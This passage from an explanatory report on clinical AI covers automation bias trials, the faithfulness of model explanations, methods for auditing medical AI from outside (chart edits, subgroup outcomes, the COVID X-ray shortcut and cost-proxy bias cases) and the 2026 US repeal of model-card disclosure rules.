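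This signal would fail in the invented pneumonia case, because the model's low predictions for patients with asthma were accurate on old records. A screen showing the model's accuracy for "patients with asthma and rapid breathing" would encourage the doctor to trust the 8% prediction.

Xu and colleagues recommend that clinicians commit to a diagnosis before seeing the AI's. This gives clinicians an independent opinion to compare with the advice, but it could also make them slower to accept a good correction. Spitzer and colleagues cite research on older diagnostic software in which early suggestions significantly improved accuracy, while suggestions made after physicians had formed their own hypotheses helped only minimally. *AI Consilium* describes a 2026 randomised trial by Everett and colleagues in which AI improved diagnosis whether it gave the first or the second opinion.

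Deciding first does not fully protect physicians either. Those in the CORA trial decided before seeing CORA's advice and still gave up some right answers when it was wrong.

**Withholding uncertain advice.** Software can also withhold advice when its prediction is uncertain, which researchers call selective prediction. The title of *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall but Increases False Negatives* (2025) states its finding. A hospital would have to decide whether fewer errors overall are worth more missed disease, and the answer would be different for a stroke scan than for a mole.

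**Information about validation.** The FDA recommends that developers describe how they validated their software. *Evaluating Physician-AI Interaction for Cancer Management* (Hussain, Lam and colleagues, 2024) tested how physicians use such information. Thirty-two physicians chose between two treatments for 12 invented patients with multiple myeloma, a blood cancer. They first saw results from a simulated clinical trial, then a simulated model's predictions for the patient, and finally details of how the model had been trained and validated. When the model's predictions contradicted the trial results, most physicians moved towards the treatment the model favoured, often before they had seen those details. Afterwards they rated the model as more reliable but were largely unable to describe how it had been validated. A developer could disclose all the validation information the FDA recommends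 and still have users who rely on the software without reviewing that information.

### Why the results differ

Expertise seems to protect clinicians from wrong AI advice, but being a doctor is a poor measure of expertise. In the Seoul study, greater expertise roughly halved the odds of accepting an incorrect suggestion (odds ratio 0.54). Yet wrong advice misled hospital clinicians in the *JAMA* study and physicians with AI training in Pakistan. The protection probably comes from being able to solve the particular case without help. By that standard, the family doctors who named 11.5% of the skin diseases were hardly experts, so their apparent resistance to wrong advice needs another explanation. Their accuracy may have been too low to fall much further.

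The quality of the advice varies even more. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a crossover trial in which pathologists made 5,264 assessments with AI help. The displayed prediction was wrong in 120 of them (2.3%), and harm from adopting wrong advice occurred in 12 (0.2%). The overall harm rate was low largely because wrong advice was rare. Among the 120 wrong predictions, the harm rate was 10%, which is still encouraging but not directly comparable with the rates from trials that use other definitions.

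Experiments on automation bias need many more errors than this to have enough wrong cases to analyse. The Pakistani trial inserted errors into half its recommendations. Such a high error rate could make automation bias look smaller than it is, because users who notice several mistakes may become suspicious. A clinician whose software has been right 200 times in a row has less reason to look closely at the next suggestion.

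Most of the participants also worked from short written cases or single images. They could not examine the patient, order another test or ask a colleague, all of which help clinicians catch errors in practice. But nobody interrupted them and no patient was at risk. It is hard to say which of these differences matters more. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* uses a somewhat more realistic design, in which physicians interview a simulated patient by voice while an AI system assists. Its researchers expected the assistance to raise accuracy but also lead physicians to submit more of the AI's wrong diagnoses.

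Good advice may do little if clinicians don't use it well. *AI Consilium* summarises a randomised trial by Goh and colleagues in which access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning, although GPT-4 alone did well. In a later trial by the same group, physicians with GPT-4 scored higher on patient management but took longer.

### Faithfulness and the quality of decisions

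None of these trials tests whether a more faithful explanation leads to better decisions, and some could not have. In the Johns Hopkins experiment, three radiologists prepared the explanations, so there was no model for them to be faithful to. In the dermatology experiments, one model chose the diagnosis, and GPT-4V, which had no access to that model's workings, was instructed to explain it. GPT-4V's text could describe the photograph accurately, but it could match the first model's reasons only by chance.

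The studies that graded explanations measured the quality of their content, not whether they reflected how the model reached its answer. Three dermatologists rated how correct and informative Xu and colleagues' explanations were against the photographs. Spitzer's step-by-step text did come from the model that made the diagnosis, but the team assessed whether it was medically correct and did not test whether the steps had influenced GPT-4's answer.

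An experiment could use the invented pneumonia patient to test whether a faithful explanation helps doctors reject a bad prediction. Every doctor would see the predicted risk of 8%. One group would read the faithful explanation, that asthma had lowered the risk from 18%. The other would read an unfaithful one, that the risk reflected the patient's age and steady oxygen level. The texts should match in length and tone, but they could not match in plausibility, because a faithful explanation of a bad prediction helps the doctor by looking wrong. The researchers would then count how many doctors in each group rejected the 8%. They would also need patients for whom the model is right, because a faithful explanation of a sound prediction can look strange too, and explanations that led doctors to reject both sound and bad predictions would not help them.

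## Auditing a clinical system from outside

A persuasive explanation can lead doctors and patients to accept wrong advice, so a hospital needs a way to check a system without relying on its explanations. An auditor can use inputs, outputs and patient records to find out how the system responds to chosen cases, how often its predictions come true, whether editing a chart changes its advice, and which patients it serves badly. This evidence rarely shows how the model computed an answer.

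A hospital can't assume that somebody has already done this work. According to The Regulatory Review's *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026), randomised trials supported fewer than 2% of the AI devices the FDA had authorised by the end of 2025.

### How an audit works

An audit starts with a claim that evidence could refute, such as "The pneumonia score is safe for deciding whom to send home, including patients with asthma." From this claim, the auditor knows which decision, patients and harm to examine. "The pneumonia score is accurate" would be too vague.

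The auditor then needs two sets of cases. A random sample of the hospital's recent patients gives realistic error rates but often misses rare failures. If 300 random cases produce no dangerous answers, the true rate of dangerous answers could still be about 1%, because a system with that rate would produce none in 300 cases about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). So the auditor adds cases that seem likely to cause errors, such as pregnant women or patients with asthma, and reports those results separately. The auditor keeps both sets from the supplier so that the supplier can't tune the product to pass.

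Next, the auditor changes one factor at a time. Suppose an auditor changes only the patient's stated race in 500 charts. The advice moves from admission to home treatment in 30 charts (b) and the other way in 10 (c). The net shift towards home treatment, with its approximate 95% margin of error, is

(b − c)/n ± 1.96 × √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

or 4.0 ± 2.5 percentage points. The auditor should also resubmit the unedited charts, because a language model may change its answer for no reason. If 40 answers changed then too, the total of 40 in the race test would be unremarkable. The imbalance between 30 and 10 would still need explaining, since random variation should move about as many charts in each direction.

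Some changes in advice are medically justified. Changing the patient's sex on a chart, for example, can raise the possibility of pregnancy. Clinicians should therefore judge whether the two versions of a chart call for different care, preferably before they see the system's recommendations.

Comparing a model's performance across subgroups and sites requires patient outcomes as well as the model's outputs. Andrew Wong and colleagues made such a comparison in 2021 for a sepsis model from Epic. They used data from 38,455 hospital stays at Michigan Medicine and needed no explanation method. The model's AUC was 0.63, well below the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported. At the threshold they tested, it raised alerts in 18% of stays but missed 67% of the patients with sepsis.

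Comparing outcomes would not expose the asthma effect in the invented pneumonia model, so the auditor needs the edited charts as well.

The hospital should repeat the audit after each update, including changes to the prompt, the search index or the alert threshold. It should rerun the old cases to see what has changed, and add new ones in case developers have tuned the system to the old ones.

### COVID-19 on chest X-rays

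Early in the pandemic, many groups published networks that seemed to detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays almost perfectly. Alex DeGrave, Joseph Janizek and Su-In Lee audited this approach in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2021). The training data was already suspect, because X-rays of infected and uninfected patients often came from different collections. A network could therefore do well by recognising the collection.

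DeGrave and colleagues trained networks on such data and tested them on new images from the same sources, then on images from other hospitals. The AUC fell from about 0.99 to below 0.8. This comparison used only images and diagnoses, and it showed that much of the networks' apparent skill did not transfer, but it did not show what they had learned instead.

The researchers used explanation methods to find features that might be influencing the networks' predictions. Attribution maps highlighted the letters that mark the left or right side of the body, along with the edges of the image. The researchers also trained a generative network to make X-rays of infected patients look like those of uninfected ones, and vice versa. It altered some of the same features. They then swapped markers between real images, which changed the networks' predictions. The swap is the strongest evidence because it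 directly tested the markers' effect on the model.

They also warn that testing at another hospital can miss a shortcut. If both hospitals X-ray their sickest patients with a portable machine that prints a marker, a network that relies on the marker will do well at both.

### Skin photographs that dermatologists compared

DeGrave, Lee and other colleagues later audited five classifiers that distinguish melanomas from harmless lookalikes, in *Auditing the inference processes of medical-image classifiers by leveraging generative AI and the expertise of physicians* (2023). For each photograph, a generative model produced counterfactual explanations in the form of similar images that a classifier rated as more or less likely to be melanoma. Dermatologists then described how the images differed.

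The classifiers responded to the pattern of pigment in the lesion, as dermatologists do. They also responded to the texture of the surrounding skin and the photograph's colour balance, which could vary with the camera or the lighting. These findings came from the explanation method and the dermatologists' readings. Determining how many patients had received a wrong result because of colour balance would require outcome data.

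A generated image may differ from the original in several ways at once, so the dermatologists' descriptions are also hypotheses to test. For example, an auditor could test the effect of colour balance by altering only that in real photographs and rerunning the classifier.

### Healthcare costs as a stand-in for illness

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019), by Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues, describes a different kind of fault in a commercial risk score. Hospitals and insurers used the score to choose patients for programmes that give extra help to people with complex needs. The researchers obtained the scores, medical records and costs of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large teaching hospital.

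Patients at or above the 97th percentile of the score qualified automatically. At that threshold, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients 3.8, so Black patients had to be sicker to qualify. The researchers calculated that removing this gap would raise the Black share of automatically selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The cause was the outcome the developers chose to predict. The score estimated future healthcare costs, and care for Black patients cost about $1,800 less a year than care for white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. The California Department of Justice (2026), in a letter citing the study, attributes the lower costs to poorer access to care. To test whether the choice of outcome was the cause, Obermeyer and colleagues trained new models on the same data. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the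 model predicted cost and 26.7% when it predicted active chronic conditions.

The auditors found all of this from data and outcomes. The algorithm did not use race as an input, so editing a patient's race would not have changed the score. A feature attribution would probably have ranked past costs and diagnoses highly, which looks sensible in a model that predicts costs. An accuracy test could also have missed the bias, because the score predicted costs about equally well for both groups. The auditors found it by testing the claim that mattered to patients, that people with equal scores were equally ill.

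### Demographic details in language models

Language models are easier to audit by editing their input, because changing one sentence can change who the patient is. In *Sociodemographic biases in medical decision making by large language models* (2025), Mahmud Omar and colleagues gave nine models 1,000 emergency department cases, half real and half synthetic. Each case appeared in 32 versions with the same clinical details but different descriptions of the patient. The models produced more than 1.7 million outputs.

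Models recommended advanced imaging such as CT and MRI more often for patients described as high-income. For some groups of LGBTQIA+ patients, they recommended mental health assessments six to seven times as often as physicians considered appropriate. The physicians' judgement is needed because a difference between the recommendations for two descriptions does not by itself show which one is wrong. Homelessness, for instance, can be a good reason to change a discharge plan.

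Smaller audits can reveal errors that averages hide. The California letter describes a 2025 study of psychiatric cases led by Cedars-Sinai, a Los Angeles hospital. Two models suggested medication for a patient with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder when the case did not mention race, but not when it did. Another model suggested guardianship in depression cases that stated the patient's race. These cases show that such errors can happen, but there are too few to estimate how often.

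Auditors can also edit details unrelated to the patient's identity. *The Medium is the Message* (2025), by Abinitha Gourabathina and colleagues, added typing errors, extra spaces and hesitant or emotional wording to patients' messages. Models then recommended managing the problem at home about 7% to 9% more often. Patients who write less fluently could therefore get worse advice even if the model receives no other information about them. The 2026 edit tests of stated reasoning found similar instability.

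### Records for reconstructing one decision

An audit of many cases reveals a pattern, but it cannot tell investigators what happened to one patient. Suppose the invented pneumonia patient went home on a language model's advice and died, and that the investigation begins four months later. The investigators would need these records:

| Record | Why the investigators need it |
|---|---|
| Exact model version and settings | To rerun the same system |
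| Full prompt, including hidden instructions, chart text and the referral letter | To see what information reached the model, and to edit it |
| Text of the retrieved passages | A saved link may now open a revised guideline |
| Complete output | To compare it with the reruns |
| What appeared on the clinician's screen, and when | The clinician may have seen only part of the output, or seen it after deciding |
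| What the clinician did, with reasons for any override | To separate the advice from the decision |

The EU's logging duty will cover some of this for high-risk systems. Liu, Chen and Ko, who described the dialysis model, say that generative tools need controls including version management, source traceability and human verification. Pan also recommends logging what happens to the patient after an override, which would let a hospital learn whether its doctors were right to disagree with the system.

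WISeR, a Medicare pilot, uses AI to help decide whether to approve certain treatments in advance. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) recounts how the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, obtained records of the pilot through a lawsuit. In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests, and the rate rose to 84% after clinicians reviewed the requests. If the reviewers overturned none of the AI's approvals, they approved 58% of the requests it had not approved. Without a separate record of the AI's output, nobody outside could have known how much the review changed, though the figures don't prove that the reviewers were right each time.

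Investigators should treat any reasoning text in the log with care. A saved paragraph about the invented patient's steady oxygen level is good evidence that the model wrote it, and the screen record can establish that the doctor saw it. The paragraph may help explain the doctor's decision. It is not evidence that the oxygen level led to the model's advice, because saving the text does not make it a more faithful account of how the model reached that advice.

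To test whether the referral letter influenced the model's advice, the investigators would have to rerun the case on the same version of the model, with and without the letter. If the model recommended home treatment in 18 of 20 runs with the letter and in 6 of 20 without it, that would be strong evidence that the letter influenced its advice in this case, even though the letter did not appear in the logged reasoning.

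This test fails if the original version no longer exists. The supplier of a hosted model runs it on its own computers and may replace it, or change its hidden instructions or safety filters, without telling the hospital. The investigators would then be testing a different system. Even if that system recommended admission, the original could still have recommended home treatment, and if both gave the same advice, they could have reached it in different ways.

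An average score can hide how much a model's answers change between versions. In *How is ChatGPT's behavior changing over time?* (2023), Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4. Accuracy on questions from the US medical licensing exam fell from about 87% to 82%, but about 12% of individual answers were different. A hospital can reduce this problem by using a dated version that the supplier promises not to alter, although suppliers eventually retire these versions. If the hospital stores its own copy of an open model, it can keep using that version after the supplier retires it.

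### Disclosure rules in the United States

An outside auditor can work faster with some basic facts from the developer. HTI-1, a federal rule that became final in January 2024, made many developers supply them. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), which certifies software for patient records, issued the rule. Certification is voluntary, but certified software supports care in more than 96% of American hospitals, according to Healthcare Finance News' *HHS finalizes interoperability, algorithm transparency final rule*.

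Since January 2025, developers of certified software that includes a predictive tool have had to give its users 31 "source attributes", often called a model card. According to Nonalgorithmic, these cover who built and paid for the tool, its intended patients, known risks, training data, validation, performance and monitoring plans. Developers also had to manage the tool's risks. A model card describes the tool in general, so it cannot explain the tool's advice about one patient.

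In December 2025, ONC proposed a rule, HTI-5, that would abolish both requirements. ONC argued that most clinicians lacked the time or technical background to use the cards, and that it had no public evidence that any doctor, nurse or administrator had opened one. In HTI-1, it had predicted that better sepsis models alone would save up to $3 billion over ten years, but it now saw no sign of such benefits. It also cited the cost to developers, the unfairness of exempting their uncertified competitors, and President Trump's order to remove barriers to AI.

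The lack of public evidence is a weak argument because the requirement was less than a year old, and hospital committees that reject a product after reading its card seldom publish the decision. Nonalgorithmic adds that the cards mostly served the teams that buy software and oversee its safety, and that bedside clinicians were never the main readers.

The California Department of Justice drew on an inquiry into hospital algorithms that it began in 2022. Many hospitals reported that they had little insight into how suppliers had built their tools and relied on the suppliers' assurances that the tools were unbiased. The department also argued that hospitals need the information to comply with federal anti-discrimination law, which requires reasonable efforts to identify tools that use factors such as race, sex or age. According to Healthcare Dive, the American Medical Association called the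 cards the only enforceable transparency baseline for AI within physicians' workflows. The American Medical Informatics Association supported the wider aims of HTI-5 but warned that dropping AI transparency could bring unintended risks (AMIA, 2026).

Supporters of the cards had better evidence of demand than of benefit. California's letter cites a survey by the Coalition for Health AI in which about 90% of more than 150 responses rated transparency as important. The respondents were members of a group that promotes model cards, and the letter gives no example of a card that prevented harm. The coalition has also introduced its own cards in 36 health systems. This shows that hospitals want the information, but ONC could equally conclude that they can get it without a federal rule. Large health systems probably have more power than small hospitals to insist on it.

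ONC published the final rule on 28 October 2026. It had proposed to remove 34 of the programme's 60 certification criteria but removed only 14. It kept its plan to abolish the model cards and the risk management duty. Nonalgorithmic reports that a large majority of comments opposed the removal. ONC acknowledged the value of transparency but held that the safety of algorithms was a matter for the FDA and the federal nondiscrimination rule. However, the FDA does not review many of the tools in patient records. *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026) reports savings of $1.55 billion from the whole rule, not just from abolishing the model cards.

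According to GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services*, most of the rule takes effect on 28 December 2026. The disclosure requirement is therefore still in force in early December, but only for a few more weeks.

Hospitals can still demand the same information in their contracts, and Nonalgorithmic advises them to do so at purchase and again with each update. In the earlier cases, a card that named cost as the predicted outcome might have prompted a buyer to ask whether cost measured need, and one that listed separate sources for infected and uninfected patients would have pointed auditors to the shortcut in the X-rays. The contract could also require notice before a hosted model changes and access to the old version for as long as an investigation might need it.
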